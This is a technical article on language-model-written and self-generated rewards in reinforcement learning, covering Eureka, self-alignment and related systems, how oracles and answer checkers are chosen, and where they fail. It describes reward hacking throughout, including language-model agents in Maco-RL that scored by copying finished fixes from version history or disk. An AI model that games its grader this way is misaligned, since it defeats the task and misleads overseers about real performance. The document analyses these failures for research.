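# Oracle Reward and Self-Generated Reward: Does a Reward Refined by a Language Model Track the True Task Objective?

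## Rewards, policies and the loop in which a language model revises a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical score called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase that score. Since about 2023, researchers have been using large language models to supply the reward. A language model can write a reward function as code, read a summary of what an agent learned from it, and revise the code. It can also grade its own answers and then train on the grades. In both cases, the system optimises a score that it produced itself, while the people who run it care whether the task got done.

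### An arm, a cabinet and two rewards

Take a simulated robot arm that has to open a cabinet. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave this task to a language model that writes reward code. The success test is one line long: it pays 1 if the cabinet's joint has moved past 0.39, and 0 otherwise. (The instruction mentions a door, but the joint belongs to the top drawer, so the arm really learns to pull out a drawer.)

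At every moment the arm and the cabinet are in some state, which reaches the arm's controller as 23 numbers. The controller responds with an action, 9 numbers that move the arm and its fingers. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy; formally, a policy gives each state a probability distribution over actions. One attempt leaves behind a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and the sum of the rewards along a trajectory is its return. The learning algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest expected return under the reward R,

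$$J(\pi; R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t)\,\middle|\,\pi\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps.

The success test makes a poor teacher. An untrained arm waves about and almost never opens anything, so nearly every trajectory returns 0, and a near miss looks the same to the learning algorithm as an arm that never moved. A reward like this is sparse. A dense reward pays something at every step, for partial progress. One that the language model wrote for the cabinet adds up three terms:

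$$R = \frac{1}{1+20d} + e^{-20(l+r)} + e^{20x}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the hand to the handle, $l$ and $r$ are the distances from the two fingers to it, and $x$ is how far the drawer has come out. The first two terms, for reaching and gripping, never exceed 1. The third equals 1 while the drawer is shut and about 2,440 at the success threshold. So the reward guides the arm only weakly towards the handle, and once the arm grips it, almost all the reward comes from pulling the drawer open.

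The same reward terms can fail when they are weighted differently. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (Zeng, Mu and Shao, 2024) describes such a failure on cabinet tasks from *ManiSkill2* (2023), a benchmark of simulated robot manipulation. The reward for reaching was large and the reward for pulling was relatively small. The policy settled into touching the handle and staying there, because a clumsy pull tends to lose contact, which lowers the reward. Suppose, for illustration, that contact earns 1 per step over 200 steps. Holding still returns 200. An early attempt at pulling that loses contact for 60 steps and earns 30 for the drawer's movement returns 170. Because that return is lower, the learning algorithm steers the policy away from pulling, which the task requires.

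This is reward hacking, a rise in the optimised reward caused by behaviour that does not serve the task objective. The task objective is what the designer wants done, whether or not anyone has put it into numbers. Engineers who write drawer rewards by hand are aware of this risk. In *HANDFUL* (2026), a project on dexterous robot hands, the term for bringing the palm to the handle jumps to its maximum as soon as the drawer starts to move, and the term for bringing the fingertips there does the same once the drawer is open far enough. After that, drifting off the handle no longer lowers the reward for reaching it.

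A policy can also hack its reward while getting better at the task, which makes the hacking harder to spot from the success rate alone. *CriticHack* (2026) trained policies on a drawer task, some with a ground-truth reward and some with Robometer, a learned reward that judges the robot visually. Both rewards raised the success rate. Robometer also raised the rate at which the robot failed by going for the wrong object, to about 9 percentage points above the rate with the ground-truth reward. The task, layout and optimiser were the same, so the difference came from the reward.

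### The reward design problem

Reinforcement learning theory mostly takes the reward as given. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked instead what makes one reward better than another, and later work on language-model rewards builds on their answer. In the form that Ma and colleagues use, the problem has an environment, a space $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate rewards, a learning algorithm $A$ that turns a reward $R$ into a policy $A(R)$, and a fitness function $F$ that gives any finished policy a score. The designer wants the reward that solves

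$$\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} F(A(R))$$

For the cabinet, $F$ is the success test, averaged over many attempts. (The 2009 version differs a little. There $F$ scores the agent's whole history, early fumbling included, and the average runs over many environments, so a reward that teaches quickly earns credit for its speed.)

In this formula $R$ appears only inside $A(R)$, so a reward counts as good if training on it produces a good policy, regardless of how well it describes the task. A good training reward therefore need not look much like the objective.

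Singh and colleagues demonstrated this on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness goes up by one for every step on which it is not hungry. Water adds nothing directly, but the agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best reward based only on eating also penalized thirst. Fitness peaked at a small penalty of 0.04, with rewards allowed to range from −1 to 1. Some other reward functions rewarded quenching thirst so highly that the agent did not eat often enough, so a term that helps at one weight can lead to reward hacking at another.

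$F$ also depends on the learning algorithm. In the same experiment, a reward that was positive when the agent was not hungry and zero otherwise did very badly. Allowing the reward for being hungry to be negative helped a lot. In theory this should hardly matter, since shifting every reward by a constant leaves the best behaviour unchanged. It probably helped because small negative rewards make actions the agent has tried look worse than untried ones, which leads it to explore.

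In *Text2Reward*, another system in which a language model writes reward code, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tuned the learning algorithm's settings until the human engineers' rewards gave their best results, then kept those settings for the language model's rewards. The comparison therefore favours the engineers' rewards. A machine-written reward that performs worse than an engineer's under these settings might perform better under others.

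Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the best reward in the space can never do worse than rewarding fitness directly, because the direct reward is one of the candidates. This guarantee applies to the reward that maximizes $F(A(R))$, and finding that reward requires querying $F$. A loop that picks its rewards by some other standard has no such guarantee.

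### Three things called an oracle

Judging a learned reward requires a signal to treat as the truth about the task objective, called the oracle reward. Papers use the word "oracle" for different things. Xie and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues use it for the dense reward that human experts supplied with the simulator. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents for a racing game, uses it for a sparse reward of the kind that measures success. In work on language models, reference answers serve as the oracle.

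A fitness function such as the cabinet's success test is usually the closest of these to the objective, but it still leaves things out. In *ManiSkill* (2021), the forerunner of *ManiSkill2*, a door counts as open when it has reached 90% of its range and then stays still, whether the robot grabs the handle or the side of the door. Xie and colleagues note that a person who asks for an open cabinet would rather have the robot use the handle, since pulling at the edge is more likely to damage the furniture and the robot. A policy that pulls the door open by its edge still gets the full fitness score. The *Eureka* cabinet test doesn't even require the drawer to come to rest.

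An expert-written reward, by contrast, is somebody's attempt at solving the reward design problem. The one for the simulated cabinet, printed in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025), has terms for the hand's distance and rotation, the fingers' position around the handle and the drawer's opening, a penalty on large actions, and bonuses at three stages of opening. It reflects a lot of sensible judgement, but it isn't guaranteed to be the best reward. On a task in which a two-armed robot pushes a chair, Zeng and colleagues trained a policy to 83.65% success with a refined reward, while a policy trained with the expert reward peaked at 35.34%. On the cabinet door, Xie and colleagues found that a policy learned faster with a machine-written reward than with the expert one, apparently because the machine-written reward left out the last stage, in which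 the arm steadies the door.

Over a training run, the values of the three-term cabinet reward had a correlation of −0.30 with those of the expert-written reward, so the two weakly tended to move in opposite directions. The policy trained on the three-term reward still beat the expert-trained one on the success test. Anyone who judged rewards by their agreement with the expert reward would have rejected the better one. However, the expert reward was not hard to beat here. By the score that Ma and colleagues give, the new reward's gain over training on the success test alone was about 12 times the gap between training on the expert reward and training on the success test alone. Since a success rate cannot exceed 1, that gap was at most about 8 percentage points.

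An answer key is the set of reference answers or tests that decides whether a language model's output is correct, and a reward based on it is often called a gold reward. Like a fitness function, a gold reward has the weakness that it is based on the result and mostly not on how the model produced it. During the training described in *Maco-RL* (2026), language-model agents working on programming tasks earned reward by finding the finished fix in the project's version history or by copying the target function from a spare copy on disk.

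Confusing an expert-written reward with a fitness function leads to wrong conclusions. The claim "our reward outperforms the oracle" makes sense, and is sometimes true, when the oracle is an expert-written reward and performance is measured by a fitness function, but it makes no sense when the oracle is that fitness function. Low agreement with an expert-written reward may mean only that the learned reward leads the robot arm to open the drawer in a different way, whereas a drop in the success rate is bad however the arm moves.

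### The refinement loop

Choosing $R$ by hand takes many rounds of trial and error, and the language model takes over this work. The Gran Turismo study describes a general scheme that covers several earlier systems. Its five main steps are shown below for the cabinet.

1. The language model *proposes* one or more rewards. It gets the task in words, along with the names of the quantities it may use, such as the handle's position. Drafts don't always run; Xie and colleagues execute the code and return any error messages to the model, which cut the error rate from 10% to near zero.
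2. A learning algorithm *trains* a policy on each candidate.
3. The system *observes* the trained policy. It may record trajectories, video, the success rate, or the value of each reward term over the course of training.
4. Something *compares* the behaviour with what the designer wants. It can be a fitness function, a person watching the video, or a language model's own opinion.
5. The language model, or a fitting procedure that it steers, *revises* the reward in the light of the comparison. If the arm is stuck on the handle, the pull term gets a larger weight. If it yanks at the door's edge, a user can type "use the door handles" and get new code.

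Then the loop starts again with the revised reward.

Training is usually the slowest step. Xie and colleagues needed up to ten hours to train a single policy on the harder manipulation tasks. Training a production-grade racing agent takes about ten days on one high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, so the Gran Turismo researchers gave each candidate 300 rounds of training instead of 1,500 and trained in full only at the end. The comparison in step 4 therefore concerns a partly trained policy. A reward that looks harmless after 300 rounds could still contain an exploit that the policy takes 1,000 rounds to find.

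The fourth step matters most for whether the result can be trusted. If a fitness function makes the comparison, the loop is a direct but noisy search for the maximum of $F(A(R))$. If the language model makes it, the same model both writes and judges the reward, so a mistaken idea of the task can affect both and go undetected.

These loops are used in two main settings. In the cabinet setting, the language model writes reward code for a separate agent. The language model doesn't change while the agent learns, and a person can read the code and see, for instance, that it gives pulling too little weight.

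In the other setting, the language model is the agent and grades its own answers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) sets out how the same vocabulary applies. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the trajectory is the complete answer. A reward for a correct final answer arrives only at the last token, so it is as sparse as the cabinet's success test. Where no answer key exists, the model can score its own work or train on a majority-vote reward, which is given for whichever answer is most common among the model's own samples.

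Here the five steps merge. Each training update changes the model and therefore the grader, unless a separate frozen copy does the grading. The reward changes during training without anyone deciding to revise it, and a mistake in it cannot be traced to a line of code.

In both settings, the person running the loop can see the self-generated reward rise, but needs to know whether the oracle reward is rising too and whether it will keep rising as the optimisation gets stronger.

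## Choosing the oracle and deciding how much of it the loop may see

Before training the first policy, the person running a refinement loop has to choose an oracle, the measure that will count as the truth about the task, and then decide whether the loop may consult it. Both decisions affect what the final score means. Suppose two loops end with the same success rate, but the first checked the success rates of 400 trained policies during refinement and the second checked none. Only the second gives much evidence that the language model understood the task.

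### What will count as the truth

Expert-written rewards are themselves only attempts to solve the reward design problem, so the oracle is usually a fitness function or an answer key. Even these can miss the task objective badly. Ma and colleagues list the fitness function F for each of the 29 robot tasks on which they tested *Eureka*. In the Kettle task, two robot hands have to pour water from a kettle into a bucket. F is 1 if the kettle's spout is within a distance of 0.05 of the bucket, so a policy can get the full score without pouring any water.

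F sometimes contradicts the written task. Two of the door tasks are described as closing an open door, but one test passes when a door-handle distance is above 0.5 and the other when it is below 0.5. Unless that variable means different things in the two simulations, at least one test rewards the opposite of its description. A language model given only that description would probably write a reward for the movement that fails the test, and its low score under F would make it look incompetent.

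F can also match its description and still miss something people want. For a simulated humanoid told to run as fast as possible, F measures speed. Ma and colleagues tried a version of their loop that used a person's typed comments on the gait instead of F. The resulting runner was slower (5.58 against 7.53), but 15 of 20 students who watched both on video preferred it, apparently because it looked more stable. The sample is small, and the faster runner better satisfies the instruction as written. But speed alone is a poor oracle for anyone who agrees with the 15.

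It helps to ask which policies could pass a proposed test without doing the task well. For the kettle, where small balls can stand in for water, the test could count the balls that land in the bucket. A better test that is impractical to run on hundreds of policies can still serve as a final check on a handful. Sometimes nobody has a usable F. Ma and colleagues point out in their Gran Turismo study that success can be too vague or complex to quantify, or can depend on human experts whose time is too expensive to use during training.

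### Four levels of access

The loop has the most access to the oracle when the oracle scores every candidate reward. The loop trains a policy on each reward, measures F, and keeps the reward with the best score. *Eureka* works this way.

A more limited arrangement uses the oracle only to trigger or stop revision. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), the language model writes one reward, a short probe run trains a policy on it, and the loop stops if the success rate reaches a set threshold. Otherwise, the language model receives the success rate and a diagnosis of the failure, and rewrites the reward. Because no step compares candidates, the loop keeps the latest reward, which may not be the best. If no probe run reaches the threshold, the last rewrite goes into full training untested. Zeng and colleagues fit a reward to a language model's rankings. They also stop at a satisfactory success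 rate, and a low rate can trigger an extra adjustment.

The oracle can also label a few cases and take no further part. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) starts from a small set of expert trajectories and a set of bad ones, for example eight of each per task in a simulated maze. The language model writes code meant to score the expert states high and the others low, and it gets back the states that the code scored wrongly. A policy then trains on the best reward, and the method adds its trajectories to the bad examples even if the policy has started to do the task well, in which case some of those labels will be wrong. On four simulated walking and running tasks, policies trained on rewards written by GPT-4o earned between 3% and 23% less true return than policies trained on the true reward.

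Language models in training can also be given partial access to an oracle. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of faulty graders, describes two cases. In one, the usual grader had a fault that the model could exploit. Consulting a trusted oracle on every tenth training step turned a stalled run into a slow one, but preventing a collapse (a sharp fall in oracle reward while the optimised reward stays high) required consulting it on every second step. In the other, the model graded itself, and correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse, but only when the researchers targeted particular problems instead of choosing them at random.

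The strictest designs use the oracle only in the final test. The Gran Turismo study assumes this restriction, and *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) selects candidates using metrics from its system's own analyser module.

Someone who only wants a good policy, and has an F that they trust and can easily compute, has no reason to withhold it from the loop. Withholding F matters when the loop will eventually be used on tasks that have no F, because only a test with F hidden resembles that use.

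### How Eureka uses the oracle

*Eureka* gives the language model, GPT-4 in the original experiments, a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that computes the robot's observations. This code names the quantities a reward might need but contains no reward. The rest of the prompt is general advice on writing rewards.

GPT-4 then writes 16 rewards independently. Some of them crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran. Each working reward trains one policy, F scores that policy, and the loop selects

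$$R_{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{k = 1, \dots, 16} F(A(R_k))$$

The winning candidate goes back into the prompt with a report on how its training went, and GPT-4 writes 16 variations on it. The search ends after five rounds. Ma and colleagues run the search five times per task and keep the best result, so F may score up to 400 candidates for a single task.

A low F shows that a reward failed but not why. The report on training, called reward reflection, addresses this by tracking each term of the reward. Each reward must return its terms separately, and the report lists their values at regular points in training, next to the success rate and the length of the attempts. The prompt includes rules for reading these numbers. If a term hardly changes during training, for instance, GPT-4 should rescale it, rewrite it or drop it.

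In one search on the humanoid task, the speed term rose from about 1 to over 200 during training, while the term for upright posture stayed at about 3.3. GPT-4 concluded that the posture term had little effect. It added a penalty for energy use and rescaled both terms, so that a speed that had earned 200 now earned about 3. The score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. When Ma and colleagues cut the report to the values of F alone, the average score on nine tasks from Isaac Gym, a robot simulator, fell by 28.6%.

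The other 20 of the 29 tasks involve a pair of robot hands. *Eureka*'s rewards matched or beat the expert-written ones on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, for a total of 24 of 29, or 83%. The abstract describes this as outperforming human experts on 83% of tasks, so that figure seems to include ties. Many of the winning rewards correlated only weakly with the expert ones.

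The learning algorithm's settings suited the expert-written rewards, but *Eureka* had the advantage that the best of up to 400 candidates was compared with a single expert reward. In two tasks where a hand turns an object, Ma and colleagues added a success bonus taken from F to GPT-4's rewards, because the expert rewards included one. The policy therefore learned partly from the oracle itself on those tasks.

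Ma and colleagues also tested whether *Eureka*'s gains came from revising rewards or only from sampling more of them. They compared two rounds of 16 rewards with a single round of 32. The single round scored lower on both sets of tasks, so revising with feedback helped more than sampling extra first attempts.

### Tree search and module reuse

Two systems from 2026 changed the search but still query F throughout. *Eureka* builds each round on the latest winner, so it discards a promising idea that happened to score badly early on. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, keep every candidate in a tree, where each reward is a node and its children are revisions of it. To decide which node to revise next, the system moves down the tree, choosing at each step the child $c$ of the current node $p$ with the highest value of

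$$\frac{Q(c) - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}} + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\log(N(p)+1)}{N(c)}} + \sigma(v(c))\right)$$

$Q(c)$ summarises the F scores of the node and its descendants, and $N$ counts visits, so the square root is larger for nodes the search has rarely visited. The last term, $v(c)$, is the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert-level policy, and $\sigma$ rescales it. Gao and colleagues added this estimate because early rewards on hard tasks often all have F scores near zero, which makes them impossible to rank by F. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks as the search goes on, so later choices depend mostly on F.

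The language model can revise the chosen reward by changing its structure or its weights. It can also reuse terms from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree, reason over the chain of revisions so far, or write a deliberately different reward. With 80 candidates per method and GPT-4o writing the rewards, *RF-Agent* reached a success rate of 0.79 on the cabinet task, compared with 0.52 for *Eureka* and 0.11 for the expert-written reward.

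*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, that rewriting a whole reward can discard good terms along with bad ones. The system keeps a pool of reward terms, called modules, and builds each reward as a weighted sum of up to five of them. In every round it trains policies on three variants and merges the modules of the successful ones into the pool. If all three fall too far below the best score so far, it returns to the earlier pool. Half of a module's weight depends on the language model's assessment of it and half on how closely its value tracked the task score F during training, so F influences even the weights. Liu and colleagues also ran the procedure three times per task and kept the best reward.

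Liu and colleagues report a 25.2% gain over the best rival on the Isaac Gym tasks and 6.6% on ten two-handed tasks, although *MLREF* had the highest mean on only four of the seven Isaac Gym tasks and two of the ten two-handed ones. The 25.2% depends heavily on the cabinet task. Each Isaac Gym score is a system's gain over training directly on F, divided by the expert-written reward's gain. On the cabinet that divisor was only 0.07, so small differences between systems change the score a lot. The last column below gives the average without the cabinet, calculated from their published means.

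| System | Cabinet success rate | Average score, seven tasks | Average score without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Eureka* | 0.397 | 2.135 | 1.64 |
| *RF-Agent* | 0.701 | 2.625 | 1.49 |
| *MLREF* | 0.997 | 3.288 | 1.56 |

When the cabinet task is excluded, the 2023 algorithm comes out ahead in this comparison, where all three systems used the same recent language model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4o, *RF-Agent* still leads *Eureka* without the cabinet task, but by 1.34 to 1.19 rather than 2.68 to 2.00. The newer systems are clearly better at the cabinet task, but the evidence that they search better in general is weaker than the headline averages suggest.

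The choice of language model may matter more than the search method. When Liu and colleagues replaced their model with the older GPT-4o, average performance on three tasks fell to 41% of the full system's. Removing the module pool reduced it only to 73%.

### What a high score on F shows

These results show that a language model can search well for rewards that score highly on F, but not that it would recognise a good reward without F. *Eureka* uses F to pick the winner of every round and the best of the five searches, and includes F in the training report. It also uses F to pick the best moment of each final training run, since the published score averages the highest value of F that each run reached. Any of these steps can compensate for a misunderstanding by the language model.

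A reward that GPT-4 wrote for a hand turning an object illustrates this. GPT-4's description of the reward included a penalty for spinning the object too fast. When the angular speed $\omega$ exceeds 5, the code subtracts $e^{-10(\omega - 5)}$. This penalty is close to 1 just above the threshold and below 0.01 at a speed of 5.5, so it shrinks as the object spins faster. The code does nearly the opposite of what the description says, yet the score rose from 9.29 to 10.43. Each candidate got only one training run, so the rise may have been luck. Either way, the loop counted the new reward as an improvement, and the mismatch between the description and the code did not affect that.

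The timing of *Eureka*'s gains is further evidence. Its best rewards did worse on average than the expert-written ones after the first round, and surpassed them only after more rounds of scoring by F.

The language model must supply a lot of information about which quantities matter for the task, because the space of possible reward programs is enormous and 80 or even 400 tries would otherwise fail to find a good one. But a loop without an oracle must also identify the good reward among 16 candidates, which is harder than producing it.

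*RF-Agent* gives a little evidence about the second ability. Performance dropped when Gao and colleagues removed both the language model's own estimates and a step in which it redescribes its finished code. The estimates therefore probably carry some information, but F was available throughout to correct them. A direct test would have the language model choose from a fixed set of candidates without seeing F, then compare the F score of its choice with those of the best candidate and a random one.

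The more candidates a loop scores on F, the more the top score depends on luck. When Liu and colleagues removed parts of *MLREF*, the reduced versions frequently produced rewards that scored well during the search but worse in the final test. Training length may explain some of that drop, because the final policies trained for 20,000 epochs and those in the search for only 3,000. Retraining from scratch with new random seeds, as all three groups do, gives a fairer score for the chosen reward, but it can't correct a bad choice of reward.

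### When the oracle is wrong

For language models, the oracle is usually a test suite or an answer checker, which extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a reference answer. According to the synthesis by Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. The checker had most often rejected these because their language, formatting or notation differed from what it was written to accept.

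Much of this depends on how the checker is configured. Another audit rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms and ran them through four configurations of widely used checkers. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of the rewrites and the most lenient accepted 95.2%. Two research groups could therefore use the same answer key and still have noticeably different oracles.

Test suites tend to fail in the other direction, since a wrong program passes if no test catches it. When researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, 80-fold, pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software repairs, a program that searched for loopholes found a patch known to be wrong that still passed on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. But stricter tests can also reject correct programs. For MBPP, another programming benchmark, researchers inspected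 programs that passed the original tests but failed an extended set, and only about half were wrong. When language models wrote tests for software repairs, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

The reference may also be wrong. In HumanEval, 11% of the reference solutions have errors, and about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a collection of human judgements on steps of mathematical reasoning.

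When a self-generated reward disagrees with the oracle, the oracle may be wrong. Suppose a self-generated reward grades 1,000 answers, 500 of them correct, without a mistake. A checker that rejects every wrong answer but recognises only 90% of correct ones will reject 550 answers, 50 of them correct. Measured against that checker, the reward appears to have a false-positive rate of 9%, because it accepted 50 of the 550 answers the checker rejected.

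More generally, if the learned reward errs on a share $e$ of cases, the oracle errs on a share $o$, and their errors are independent, they disagree on a share

$$d = e(1 - o) + o(1 - e)$$

If the reward is wrong on $e = 5\%$ of cases and the oracle is independently wrong on $o = 10\%$, they disagree on 14% of cases, and in most of those the oracle is wrong. If both make the same mistakes, the measurement misleads in the other direction, making the reward look more accurate than it is. This could easily happen if one language model wrote both the reward and the tests.

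The remedy is to have a person judge a random sample of the disagreements, which is tedious but simple. A sample of the agreements is also worth checking, since some may be shared errors. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections separately, on the policy's own outputs, at both the start and the end of training. A checker's error rate may shift as the outputs change.

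The same fault in the oracle does more damage inside the loop than in the final test. In the final test it produces a wrong score, but if the oracle scores every candidate, the search moves towards whatever the oracle wrongly accepts, such as a kettle held against a bucket with no water coming out.

### Questions for a paper that claims to need no oracle

Even when the algorithm has no access to F, F can still influence it through the researchers' decisions. To judge whether this happened, a reader needs to know who made those decisions and what information they had at the time.

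If the researchers watched the success rate and ended training near its peak, the stopping point depended on the oracle. Zeng and colleagues write that all their supervision comes from the language model, yet their loop can stop based on the success rate.

Choosing the best run raises the same problem. Ma et al. and Liu et al. openly use F to pick their best searches, which is fair because their methods already use F. But if a paper claims to do without an oracle, reporting the best of five runs by success rate amounts to querying the oracle. The paper should instead report the average over all runs, or the run its system would have picked by itself.

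The true reward's influence on thresholds and other settings is easier to overlook. Sapora and colleagues work without the true reward, but they add an extra step when a reward that separates good examples from bad ones fails to train a good policy. Someone has to judge that the policy is not good, and the obvious way is to check the true reward. The true reward could also have been used to choose any threshold for revision or the learning algorithm's settings, so those choices raise the same question.

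The prompt can also leak information about the oracle. In *MLREF*, it includes advice that success may come from aggressive or unstable movements and need not look human. This doesn't weaken Liu and colleagues' argument, because they don't claim to work without F. In a paper that did make that claim, such advice would be suspicious, because people tend to write it after seeing which behaviours score well. Worked examples can leak the answer more directly. Xie and colleagues show the language model a reward from a similar task, but first remove the expert-written reward for the current task from the pool of examples.

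In the most convincing design, researchers choose the prompt, thresholds and stopping rule using one set of tasks, then run the system on a different set without changing them. Nobody looks at F for the second set until every run has finished.

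## Fitting a reward to the language model's own rankings

Language models are poor at choosing the exact numbers in a reward function. In one example Zeng and colleagues cite, a model set a four-legged robot's target torso height to 0.3 metres for a moonwalk and, when questioned further, replied that the value was arbitrary. Comparing attempts at a task is easier for them. Zeng and colleagues therefore have GPT-4 write a reward with adjustable weights, then rank attempts by a policy trained on that reward. A fitting procedure changes the weights until the reward ranks the attempts in the same order as GPT-4 did.

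They call the method self-alignment. Unlike *Eureka*, which selects rewards by their score on F, it depends on whether GPT-4 ranks the attempts correctly.

### From a ranking to new weights

GPT-4 starts by describing the skill in words. It splits the task into steps, lists what to do and what to avoid in each, and writes the reward as a Python function whose numbers are all adjustable arguments. The function for opening a drawer has seven weights. Two of them multiply the same quantity, the distance to the handle, so only their sum affects the reward, and no ranking could be used to determine them separately.

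A policy trains on this reward for 10,000 steps in ManiSkill2 or 100 epochs in Isaac Gym. The system then collects five attempts by the current policy. If the learning algorithm stores past experience, the system adds five older attempts with rewards ranging from low to high.

The system ranks these attempts by their reward. GPT-4 ranks them separately, using a line of text per attempt that gives the final values of the quantities in the reward function. It is told to group the attempts by stage, rank them within each stage, and put later stages first. An attempt that moves the drawer slightly therefore ranks above one in which the hand almost reaches the handle.

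Every pair of attempts on which the two rankings disagree goes into a dataset, in GPT-4's order. The system adds an equal number of pairs on which they agree, so that the refit doesn't undo what already works. To fit the weights $\theta$, Zeng and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning scores into the probability of winning a comparison:

$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta R_\theta(\tau_i)}}{e^{\beta R_\theta(\tau_i)} + e^{\beta R_\theta(\tau_j)}}$$

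Here $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the return of trajectory $\tau$ under the weights $\theta$, and $\tau_i \succ \tau_j$ means that GPT-4 ranks $\tau_i$ higher. The rationality coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the ranking depends on the returns. At $\beta = 0$ either trajectory is equally likely to be ranked higher, and as $\beta$ grows the one with the higher return is almost always ranked higher. Zeng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.9. Every ranking has nonzero probability, so a few mistakes by GPT-4 cannot rule out good weights.

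Bayes' rule combines all the comparisons in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ with a prior $P(\theta)$, which is usually uniform over the allowed range:

$$P(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{(\tau_i, \tau_j) \in \mathcal{D}} P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j \mid \theta)$$

The reward code can take almost any form, so no general formula gives the best weights. The system searches for them with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which repeatedly proposes random changes to the weights and tends to keep those that make the comparisons more probable. Four searches run in parallel, at different distances from the current weights. The system replaces the current weights only if the new ones reduce the number of disagreements. If several sets reduce it equally, the system takes the one closest to the current weights. The policy then continues training on the new reward.

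### A worked example

Consider again the arm that holds the handle instead of pulling. Let its reward be touch + $w$ × pull. In attempt A, the arm keeps a firm hold but barely pulls, with touch 1 and pull 0.1. In attempt B, it loses its grip for a while but moves the drawer further, with touch 0.4 and pull 0.6. GPT-4 prefers B. With $\beta = 0.9$, the Bradley-Terry model gives that preference the probability

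$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.9(0.5w - 0.6)}}$$

| $w$ | Return of A | Return of B | Probability of preferring B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 1.2 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 0.59 |

At $w = 0.5$ the reward favours A, so it disagrees with GPT-4. The order flips at $w = 1.2$.

With only this pair in the dataset, the probability would keep rising with $w$, so the fit would push $w$ to the top of its range. Other pairs limit it. Suppose attempt C has touch 1 and pull 0.5, attempt D has touch 0.1 and pull 0.7, and GPT-4 ranks C higher because the arm is still holding the handle. The reward ranks C above D only when $w$ is below 4.5. Any value between 1.2 and 4.5 now matches GPT-4's ranking of both pairs, and the rule for ties favours values close to the old one. But at $w = 1.25$, B beats A by only 0.025, which gives the policy very little incentive to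 pull.

Weights can produce the right order without teaching the task. When there are no disagreements but the success rate is below a threshold (50% or 10%, depending on the learning algorithm), Zeng and colleagues have GPT-4 review the attempts and suggest new values for the weights that seem to be limiting the policy's success. The system uses only the direction of each suggestion, up or down, and searches again on that side of the current value. It rejects any change that creates a new disagreement. In the example, $w$ could rise to 4 but not to 5.

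### Results against the expert-written reward and Eureka

On five of the six ManiSkill2 tasks, self-alignment produced policies about as good as those trained on the expert-written reward. It helped most clearly on picking up a cube and inserting a peg, where policies almost never succeeded with GPT-4's original weights but learned with the adjusted ones. The method also improved rewards written by *Text2Reward* without human feedback.

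The sixth is the chair-pushing task mentioned earlier, where self-alignment reached 83.65% success against the expert-written reward's peak of 35.34%. The changes to the weights explain only part of that gap. With GPT-4's original weights the policy already reached 60.59%, so about half of the improvement over the expert came from the first draft of the reward. (An ablation puts the original weights at 69%, which would make the first draft's share larger still.)

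The same ablation tests refitting to GPT-4's rankings separately from the adjustments GPT-4 suggests. On the chair task, average success was 69% with fixed weights, 74% with refitting alone, 76% with adjustments alone and 84% with both. The spread over five runs was between 10 and 16 points, so the 5-point gain from refitting alone could easily be chance. On the cabinet door task, every version scored 97% or 99%.

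The weights changed as the policy improved. They first rewarded approaching the cube most, then grasping it, then carrying it to the goal. Zeng and colleagues note that a policy trained only on the final weights may not do as well, so it is worth testing the final reward on a new policy before reusing it.

Zeng and colleagues also compared self-alignment with *Eureka* on three Isaac Gym tasks. They recorded each method's highest success rate and the number of tokens GPT-4 processed.

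| Task | *Eureka*, success | Self-alignment, success | *Eureka*, tokens | Self-alignment, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | 100% | 100% | 64,698 | 15,633 |
| Door | 0% | 100% | 1,284,924 | 17,543 |
| Scissors | 0.24% | 94.54% | 1,338,778 | 130,969 |

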